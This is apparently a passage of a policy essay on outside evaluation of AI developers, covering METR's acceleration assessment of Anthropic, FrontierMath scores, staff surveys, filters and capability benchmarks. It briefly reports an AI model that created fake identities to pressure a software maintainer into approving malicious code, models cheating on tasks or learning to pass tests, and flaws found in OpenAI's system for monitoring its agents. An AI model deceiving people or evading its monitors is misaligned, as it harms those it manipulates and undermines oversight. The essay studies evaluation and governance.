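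Mowshowitz is largely right about the headline number. The system card's acceleration figure of 1.7 is inside METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so anyone who had read and believed the card learned little from METR's new estimate of 1.9.

The earlier disclosures were much less informative, because they measured something else. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to work out what eight times as much code implied (Kwa, 2026). He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and concluded that coding tools had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and his conclusion.

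Doubling researchers' productivity would not double the pace of AI progress. Cotra explains this with a simple model in which an AI system's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the company uses that power. AI research assistants improve only the efficiency, so to double overall progress they would have to make efficiency grow more than twice as fast, perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast once Cotra allows for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

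Finding efficiency improvements takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling only the researchers' work multiplies the rate of discovery by √2, about 1.4. To make discovery 2 to 3 times as fast, researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra raises this to about 10, because the easy ideas run out sooner when research speeds up.

The same model can be run in the other direction. If researchers are twice as productive, efficiency improves 1.4 times as fast and overall progress is only about 1.2 or 1.3 times as fast, which is close to what Greenblatt expected. So a careful reader could have believed Anthropic's figures on code, accepted Kwa's minimum estimate and still found METR's result surprising.

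In informal polls on the company's chat system in October, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. This would fit Cotra's estimate rather well, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Such self-reports had a poor reputation. When wunan, a LessWrong user, shared the system card with the twofold median, one reply was "I basically just don't believe it", with a reference to METR research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

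This scepticism was reasonable. A company about to sell shares benefits if investors think its research is advancing quickly, and it may also want regulators to believe the risks are under control. Readers couldn't easily tell which of these motives, if either, had influenced a given number. METR had less reason to exaggerate, and its conclusion persuaded people whom Anthropic's own figures had not.

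Mowshowitz regards their surprise as a sign that they had made a mistake earlier. He may be right, but that doesn't reduce the counterfactual value of the publication, which depends on what people would have believed without it. Cotra knew about Anthropic's statements and still changed her views substantially when METR's report came out.

METR also added information that Anthropic had not published, including its judgment that compute was not the cause, its estimate of AI's share, and its finding that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold. The public learned of this last finding almost four months late.

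The public received a simpler version. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) appeared on the day of the report. Its summary states that Anthropic is developing its systems "twice as quickly as last year". It omits the range of 1.3 to 3 and the restriction to well-specified tasks, which makes the finding seem more certain than METR had presented it. For people who don't read system cards, this was probably the first they had heard of the acceleration.

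### What happened next

The assessment is directly relevant to a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the speed-up plausibly comes from AI automating the work.

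In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR published its report on 5 November. The next day Cotra wrote that, judging by the report and the text of the policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It cited its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

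The order of events doesn't show that METR's report caused the change. Anthropic had had the full version since 22 October, before either filing, and it had the underlying data all along. It could have reached the same conclusion on its own, because of METR's private analysis, or because outsiders could now compare its policy with a published number. In the last case, publication would have contributed to the change, but Anthropic didn't mention it when explaining its decision.

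Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. His agreement is useful confirmation because he had seen the private evidence. It also supports the view that Anthropic's leaders learned little from the public report.

Others responded with proposals. Mowshowitz endorsed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena Anthropic. Later in November, Brinton used METR's graph to argue that companies should be allowed to use only publicly released models in their own research, so that outsiders could watch any acceleration as it happened. Both ideas depend on information about unreleased models, which the public graph supplied, but they are still only proposals.

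### What governments can learn in private

The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart test some models before launch, so some officials don't need to wait for a publication. The officials who run those tests learn almost nothing new about the model from a public report of the same results.

Publishing test results benefits people who cannot study the tests directly. In a 2026 test by the UK institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious code, according to a report listed by Bot Mutiny. The person maintained a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. Its staff could study the incident directly, but other maintainers needed a public account to learn that a persistent stranger with several supporters might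 be a single AI model.

Testing before launch also addresses a different question from the one METR asked. An institute that examines each model shortly before release learns what that model can do, but not necessarily how quickly the company is progressing, what is causing the progress, or how capable its models are if it never plans to release them. Unless the developer also shares its internal scores, officials who plot the launches will find it about as hard as the public does to tell a single jump from a lasting change of pace.

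Legislators have less access to the evidence than the institutes do, although they have more power to act. They can pass laws and demand documents, but first they have to know there is something worth demanding. Even a heavily redacted report can help them find out. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, from which a congressional committee can learn what kinds of material exist and who holds them. A voter who reads the same table can do little except ask a representative to follow up.

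Most countries have no institute with early access to frontier models. Their governments can wait for publications or rely on what the US, the UK or the companies choose to tell them. Evaluators offer a partial alternative. METR, for example, gives technical assistance to the European AI Office and works with the UK's institute, so some officials can question its specialists directly. But a private briefing is of limited use between governments that don't trust each other. Two countries considering a joint limit on AI development will each want evidence that the other can also see.

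The officials who understand AI models best may therefore learn the least from publication, while legislators and foreign governments learn more. This reduces its immediate effect, because the people who learn the most often have no direct role in decisions about a particular model.

### Does anyone act on the results?

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares objects that evaluations help little if nobody has a plan for reacting to a bad result, and that they can create a false sense of security. Michael Dickens, who also writes about AI risk, raises the related problem that people may ignore warnings. In the earlier example, a test that can't change the government's decision adds no value.

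METR's assessment gives this objection some support. It reported an acceleration that many specialists consider alarming, but the clearest responses in the following weeks were articles, proposals and a change of wording in a company filing. An estimate with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 is also easy to dismiss. If developers may continue until someone proves that they are causing danger, every redaction and wide interval helps them, because the people who must prove the danger have the least access to the evidence.

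Independent reviews can also create a false sense of security. In May 2026 METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the chance of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but warned that the company's argument overlooked substantial acceleration short of full automation. The review did not cover Mythos, a more capable model that Anthropic had announced in April. METR later estimated that the pace had already changed in October 2025. The November report doesn't contradict the May review, but someone who remembered only "very low" from May would have been badly prepared for it.

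A partial answer to the burden-of-proof problem is to set the rule for action in advance and let reasonable expectations trigger it. Anthropic's threshold is met if the company either observes or expects a doubling, so it could declare the threshold met before the uncertainty in the index shrinks. Such rules are useless without measurements, so it makes little sense to postpone all measurement until everyone has agreed on a plan. METR (2025) says its research directly informs companies' risk management and governments' tracking of risks.

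There is also evidence that developers sometimes change course when they get bad news about their models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. The incidents, together with an apparent acceleration in AI progress, also led a number of researchers and company leaders to favour slowing development. These responses count against the claim that information never changes anything, but they are weaker evidence for outside evaluation, because a company can learn from its own incidents without an evaluator.

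A warning that nobody acts on at first can also matter later. In the earlier example, a government that thought only 2% of models were dangerous would ignore a flag from the test. If a second test of the same quality, with unrelated mistakes, also flags the model, the probability of danger rises to about 62%, above the 20% threshold, and the government restricts the model. Neither test would reduce the average loss by itself, but together they reduce it from 2 units per model to 0.9.

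In hindsight, the first flag would look like a warning the government ignored, but the second flag would have changed nothing without it. The calculation works only if the second flag brings new evidence. Another analysis of the same Anthropic scores would repeat many of the first one's possible errors, so it should influence a government much less than comparable measurements from another developer would.

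## Can outsiders check what developers claim?

Few outsiders have had as much access as METR, so most of what the public knows about frontier models still comes from their developers. How well outsiders can check a developer's claim depends on the kind of claim. If a company announces that its model solves 25% of a set of problems, an evaluator can run the test again, given the same model, the same problems and a similar harness. If the company judges the risk of a catastrophe to be very low, the evaluator has to examine the evidence, including any that the company left out, and decide whether it supports that judgment, because there is no test to rerun. If the company says it followed its own safety policy, the evidence is in logs, internal documents and the memories of staff, which outsiders can seldom get without the company's help.

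### OpenAI's score on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI says a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said on a livestream that every other model solved less than 2% of the problems. He said o3 had solved over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", which means OpenAI had let it use a great deal of computing power on each answer.

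OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Epoch AI tested it within days and got a score of about 10%, some 15 points below the score OpenAI had reported. On a test of 300 problems, luck would rarely move either score by more than 5 points, so it can't explain the gap. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, took the gap as a reason to examine benchmark claims closely.

The most likely explanation, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, is that the December version used more computing power than the one OpenAI launched. Gülen (2025) mentions differences in the test set-up as another possibility. OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score, which matched Epoch AI's 10%. OpenAI had therefore published a good estimate for its future product but put the larger number in the announcement.

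Epoch AI's test showed customers which of OpenAI's two numbers described the model they could use. Anyone who had noticed the lower bound learned little from this, but many people had probably heard only the 25%. The test didn't show that the December claim was false, because checking that claim would have required the December version of o3 with the December settings.

The check also had a weakness, because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set that Epoch AI kept to itself. Epoch AI remained free to test any model and publish the results.

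Epoch AI had not made this arrangement clear to the public or to all the mathematicians who wrote the problems. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, quoted in The Decoder, admitted that the group should have pushed harder for permission to disclose it. OpenAI already had many of the problems and solutions when it announced o3, and only a verbal agreement prohibited it from training its models on them.

A holdout set, made up of problems the developer hasn't seen, can test such a promise. If a model has memorised the answers to the problems its developer could see, it should do much worse on the holdout. But a small holdout can reveal only a large difference. If a model scores 25% on the problems its developer has seen, luck could put its score on a holdout of 50 equally difficult problems anywhere from about 13% to 37%, even if the developer kept its word. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed that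 OpenAI's 25% score was genuine, but said that the holdout set was still in development and that nobody at Epoch AI had yet verified the score.

Epoch AI now discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access on the benchmark's page. In June 2026 it released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Rerunning a test does little to reveal such errors, because the outsider marks the answers against the same key as the developer. A close match between their scores can therefore show that the developer reported its result accurately, but not that the test is sound.

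### Sixteen answers about Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report contained a claim that is much harder to check. The company argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, had a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had done too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to rule much out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

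The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 respondents thought the model could.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticised the answers employees could choose from. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as one who put it at 45%. The government in the earlier example, which restricts a model if the probability of danger is above 20%, could not decide what to do from sixteen answers of "below 50%".

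Five of the 16 had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them directly and concluded that they either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It singled out people whose answers implied more risk, so a mistakenly reassuring answer would probably have stayed in the results. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

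The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey would help it decide whether the model needed a higher safety level, and it described the capabilities in the main table as ones "that we don't expect to see". METR doubted that staff could judge these matters accurately anyway. It had run randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity and learned not to put much trust in people's own estimates.

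METR found one clear factual error. Anthropic had counted one of the five employees it contacted as a no, although that person never directly answered the question and, as Anthropic told METR, "was clearly answering something different". In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one didn't answer. The correction is small, but METR could make it only because Anthropic had described the follow-ups in private correspondence.

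METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked part of the danger by considering only full automation. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results, progress could become massively faster even with people choosing the overall direction of the research.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the original report. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 helped persuade it, as did months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a scientific field.

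Nobody had those months of experience when Anthropic first released the model. The same survey would be much less reassuring about a new model closer to the threshold, because the company would have to decide before anyone had that experience with it. The review did not change the conclusion about Opus 4.6, so its main benefit was probably this warning about Anthropic's method.

The review's effect on Anthropic's report is less clear. METR wrote one review of the report as it first received it, and another that assumed Anthropic would correct the miscount and add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR initially told readers it expected the public report to include these changes, but an apparently later version of its page omits that sentence, so Anthropic may never have made them.

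A March review by METR (2026) offers better evidence that Anthropic revised a document. METR examined two versions of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February and a revised one that Anthropic sent on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the second version.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published a Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". It also reported signs that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

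Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that it thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

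Anthropic's public wording matched its central estimate of 1.97, so METR had not caught it misreporting a number. But the wording left out how unsure the company was about whether the true acceleration was above or below 2. If the estimate had a margin of error similar to that of METR's November estimate, which ran from 1.5 to 2.8, the chance that the true figure was above 2 would be nearly even. Anthropic suspected its estimate was too high, which reduces that chance, but "not yet" is still too confident a summary.

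Anthropic's policy uses a factor of 2 as the threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The private figures largely explain why, as does the policy's wording, which Cotra reads as requiring only an expected doubling. On that reading, a company that measured 1.97 and expected its next models to speed up research further would meet the threshold.

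Such a close result also depends on the comparison period. METR's November figure of 1.9 is the ratio of recent growth, about 29 index points a year, to an earlier rate of about 15. If the earlier rate had been 14.5, the same growth would be exactly a doubling. The policy uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and careful analysts could easily differ by half a point on that rate. A threshold like this needs a stated baseline and a rule for close results, so that a developer can't keep finding reasons to say it hasn't been reached.

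In this case, readers of the public report would have thought that Anthropic had not reached the threshold, while METR, the outside reviewer, thought it might have. They had to wait almost twelve weeks to learn this, until METR's review came out on 5 November.

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section of the same report without any additional data. They could look for gaps in Anthropic's reasoning but could not recalculate results that relied on unpublished measurements.

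### Did the company do what it said?

The August report also described a safeguard that had failed without outsiders noticing. Anthropic uses classifiers, automatic filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and first deployed models with them in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. An evaluator who tested the public model during those eleven months would probably have found working filters and concluded that the safeguard was in place.

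An outsider would have needed a list of every route by which people could reach the models, and logs showing where the filters ran, to find the gap. Anthropic disclosed the problem itself. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an external review of the Risk Report. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not requested one for the August report and should at least do so next time.

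Evaluators working inside a company can test some safeguards directly. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI examining the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. They found vulnerabilities in the system as it existed up to 21 July 2026, according to a summary by Bot Mutiny. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. A test therefore covers a safeguard only as it was at the time, and any repair the developer announces later is a new claim for outsiders to check.

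Other claims about conduct are impossible to test from outside. During its acceleration assessment, METR planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities. Anthropic dropped this part before METR had reached any conclusion. Someone with access only to the public model could not do the check instead, because a model's answers don't show how its developer divides its computing power.

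### Checking claims or producing new evidence

In September 2026 Cotra argued that it was too early to focus on having outsiders verify safety claims. Companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too general to prove or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Good test results don't prove that a model is safe, because it may have learned during training how to pass that kind of test.

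Cotra would prefer outside groups to investigate as scientists do, by forming hypotheses about the risks, looking for evidence in many different ways, and publishing as much of it as possible. Cotra calls this kind of publication evidence transparency and expects three benefits from it. Companies could learn in detail how their competitors handle safety, which is hard to discuss privately because of legal and social barriers. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less from rapid progress, could help set standards. And readers could tell whether an evaluator had been thorough or had been too friendly to the company.

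Cotra gives the example of METR's August 2026 investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. METR explained its methods but did not publish its prompts or code. Cotra, who worked on the investigation, thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the findings about as well as the people who wrote it.

METR's reviews of Anthropic mostly support this argument. METR found the February report's evidence for "very low" inadequate, but it could not say that the conclusion was wrong, because Anthropic had not given a probability for "very low" or said what finding would refute it. METR could correct Anthropic's count of survey answers and challenge its wording about the factor of 2 only because Anthropic had given specific figures. METR needed evidence from outside Anthropic's report to reach its own view of Opus 4.6.

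But checking claims can also reveal which evidence is missing. In its review of the February report, METR recommended that Anthropic track how quickly its algorithms became more efficient and how much it spent on research. METR also warned that research could speed up dramatically before AI fully automated it. By August, METR was studying that possibility with the help of Anthropic's internal data, though it may have chosen the subject for reasons unrelated to its earlier review.

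Checking a claim can also take much less work than a full assessment. METR compared a sentence in the public report with private figures and calculated a ratio, while its full assessment of acceleration took a team eleven weeks. Evaluators can also push companies to make claims that are easier to check. METR suggested adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" to Anthropic's survey. An employee who chose that answer would be making a fairly precise prediction, and if many such predictions turned out wrong, readers would know to distrust the next survey.

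New evidence still needs checking. METR's acceleration assessment relied on figures supplied by Anthropic. Cotra accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie. Similarly, evaluators who analyse a company's records have to trust that the records are accurate and reasonably complete, unless they can test some of them.

Cotra's argument is strongest for broad judgments about catastrophic risk, which may have no settled method of measurement. It is weaker for scores and safeguards, which are often specific enough to check now. For example, an outsider can discover that a filter is switched off without a complete science of AI risk.

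### Do developers write more carefully if they expect a check?

A developer that expects outsiders to examine its evidence has a reason to be more careful beforehand. That extra care could be worth more than the check itself. In the earlier example, getting a developer to admit 95% of its bad results instead of 80% was worth 3.0 units per model, while adding a second test to an honest developer's report was worth 0.9.

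Some evidence, such as the changed sabotage report of March 2026, suggests that Anthropic revises its documents when evaluators ask questions. For an earlier review, in October 2025, METR worked from drafts, so Anthropic could fix problems before publication. But in both cases the reviewer was already at work, so neither shows that Anthropic wrote its first drafts more carefully because it expected a review.

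There is little evidence on whether expecting outside review makes developers' first drafts more careful, and it is mixed. METR had already reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports by February 2026, so the company had good reason to expect further scrutiny. It still miscounted an answer in a survey of only 16 people, on which most of its argument relied. In August, METR began its acceleration assessment two days before Anthropic published its report. The company presumably knew that METR would see the private version, but it still worded the public version more confidently.

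In August, Anthropic was also more open than it might have been when it raised its estimate of misalignment risk and disclosed the eleven-month gap in its filters. Expecting scrutiny may have encouraged this. But METR had not reviewed the chemical and biological weapons sections of the February report, and it said it lacked expertise in that field. The trust had not requested an external review either, so the filter problem was probably one of the disclosures Anthropic had least reason to expect an outsider to check. Fear of a leak, or a wish to be believed about other things, could explain Anthropic's disclosure of the problem equally well.

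To measure the effect properly, researchers would need to compare first drafts that developers wrote when they expected a review with first drafts they wrote when they didn't. Counting known errors in published reports would be misleading, because evaluators find errors mainly in the sections they examine, so the unexamined sections would look the most accurate. METR partly addresses this problem by reviewing a report both as it first arrived and in its corrected form. Reviews of the first versions, collected over several years and from more than one developer, would show whether those versions were getting better.

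## What do common measures add that each developer's own tests cannot?

Even if every developer reported its results honestly, customers and governments often couldn't tell whose model was more capable, because each company tests its own models under its own settings. A company can test a competitor's public model, but it has little reason to look for the settings that suit that model best, and it can't test models the competitor hasn't released.

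A developer can change its test settings from one release to the next, as Anthropic did on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems for a model to fix. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 62.3% of the problems with a simple harness and 70.3% with one that made several attempts at once, threw out those that broke existing tests and used a scoring model to choose among the rest. The higher score covered only the 489 problems that worked on Anthropic's systems. For the Claude 4 models a few months later, Anthropic removed a planning tool from the harness and reported scores on all 500 problems.

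In August 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems, and OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5. But OpenAI had used only 477 of the problems. On the full set, GPT-5 would have scored 71.5% if it had failed the other 23 and 76.1% if it had solved them all. Although both companies disclosed what they had done, nobody could tell from the two scores which model was better.

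Developers often report results on benchmarks that no other developer uses, which leaves no other developer's results to compare them with. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared with only one model. The most common benchmark, a set of problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most common appeared in 16%.

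Developers also disagreed about what the shared benchmarks measure. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that Baack and colleagues examined presented it as a programming test. In others, developers used it as evidence of reasoning, and xAI relabelled it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

The study left out system cards and technical papers, where developers report more results, so models are probably easier to compare than these figures suggest. The variety in reported tests also doesn't prove that developers pick the ones that make their models look good, since a company that sells a coding assistant has good reason to report coding scores. But a reader who wants to compare two new models usually needs someone else to run the same tests on both.

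### One scale from many benchmarks

Epoch AI combines the scattered scores into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which they developed at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind with DeepMind's money. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

*score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))*

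Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is the benchmark's steepness. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A benchmark is steep if a small gain in capability raises the score a lot, which happens when its problems are all about equally hard.

Suppose an older model scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, and a newer model has taken only the hard one and scored 73%. If both benchmarks have a steepness of 1, a score of 73% puts a model's capability 1 unit above the benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 27% puts it 1 unit below. With the easy benchmark's difficulty set at 0, the older model's capability is 1, the hard benchmark's difficulty is 2, and the newer model's capability is 3. The formula also predicts that the newer model would score 95% on the easy benchmark.

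The result depends on the steepness. If the hard benchmark had a steepness of 2, the same scores would give it a difficulty of 1.5 and the newer model a capability of only 2. Three scores aren't enough to tell which steepness is right, so the method needs many models that have taken several of the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues leave out any model with three or fewer benchmark scores.

The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs. A program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every steepness at 1, then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty for extreme values. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would not change the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. The researchers set it at the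 difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, and fixed that test's steepness at 1.

On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI publishes the index with larger, more convenient numbers, and the index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks.

A single number hides what a model is especially good at. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. The index also still has some of the inconsistency it is meant to overcome, although combining many tests reduces it. For 14 of the benchmarks, the index relies on developer-reported scores, and many of the outside leaderboards it draws on don't use the same harness for every model.

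The order of the models is also more reliable than the distances between them. A one-unit gain means the same at the bottom of the scale as at the top only if the S-shaped curve is right. Any claim that progress has sped up depends on the distances between models.

Anthropic improved its internal measure by adapting the public index to track its own models. METR's graph of the results also let readers make their own calculations. One reader, dprkay, noticed that two unreleased models were 1.6 to 1.7 points away from public models with the same dates, and estimated that this gap was about three weeks of progress at the recent pace.

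### Measuring models in hours of human work

Most people can't interpret an index score of 2.65. METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds in 50% of attempts.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates the times for tasks that lack reliable human results. Each AI model then attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR fits an S-shaped curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the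 task length at which that chance is 50%.

If a model completes 73% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 27% of four-hour tasks, its 50% time horizon is two hours. On the curve through those results, its 80% time horizon is about 46 minutes, which is the more relevant figure for people who need reliable work.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate describes tasks of that length as a group, so a model's chance on any one of them may be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the task, so an experienced employee who already knew the project might need much less time.

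The measure let people plot models from several years and many developers on one graph, starting with GPT-2 in 2019. METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about a January 2026 update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024.

By then METR was running short of tasks that the best models usually failed, which it needs in order to see where success drops to 50%. For the January update, METR (2026) increased its set from 170 tasks to 228 and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 had measured human times. The estimates for three Anthropic models, which METR (2026), Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* give, show what happened next:

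| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The order is probably right, but the intervals overlap so much that readers can learn little from the graph about how far apart the models are. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

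*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version that METR published on 20 November, which has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The new tasks let METR measure more capable models, but a single curve can no longer represent every ability that matters in AI research.

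METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can test how much the results depend on its choices. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative he tried. The horizons were much less certain. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. In March, METR (2026) had found that most reasonable changes to its model would reduce the recent 50% horizons.

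However, a steady doubling time may not mean steady progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outsiders can't make this kind of correction to a measure that a developer keeps private.

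### Thresholds, forecasts and lags

Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is a doubling of its earlier pace of progress, so applying it requires a scale for measuring that pace. Anthropic can apply the threshold to itself using its own version of the index. But a law that applied the same threshold to several developers would need a scale that none of them controls. Otherwise, each developer could choose the version that made its progress look slowest.

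Common measures also make forecasts specific enough to be proved wrong. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. The record at the time was roughly five hours. By early March METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. She could see this ten months before the end of the year because she had forecast a quantity that someone else was measuring.

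Using these scales to predict what AI will do in ordinary work is riskier. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that index scores predict time horizons fairly well, so forecasters can use one measure to extend the other. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

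Some of that gap probably comes from the tasks, because METR's have clear instructions and an automatic grader, while a company's own research is messier and depends on unwritten knowledge. METR itself has warned about this difference, so Naam's comparison is stronger evidence against the forecasters than against the measure. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models Epoch AI tried on its own work met the standard it expects of employees, even though two of them top Epoch AI's index.

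People can also use a common scale to measure how far one group of models is behind another. They can find when the leading group first matched the trailing group's best score, or divide the gap in scores by the yearly rate of progress. When Ho, Denain and colleagues wrote their paper, the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, which is a little over four months of progress at 0.55 units a year.

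The lag matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability, the lag is roughly the time left to prepare before anyone can use that ability without the developer's safeguards. Suppose the best open-weight model is three months behind the best closed ones on a general index but six months behind on tests of hacking. A government that relied only on the general figure would expect open-weight models to match today's closed models at hacking three months too early. Individual developers are poorly placed to measure either lag, because both require running the same tests on many competitors' models.

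### How a shared measure can mislead

The more people rely on a measure, the more a developer gains by tuning its models to it. In spring 2025 the most influential ranking of AI models was Chatbot Arena. Its users type in a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns millions of votes into scores with a formula much like the index's, except that it compares a model's strength with another model's strength instead of a benchmark's difficulty. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests.

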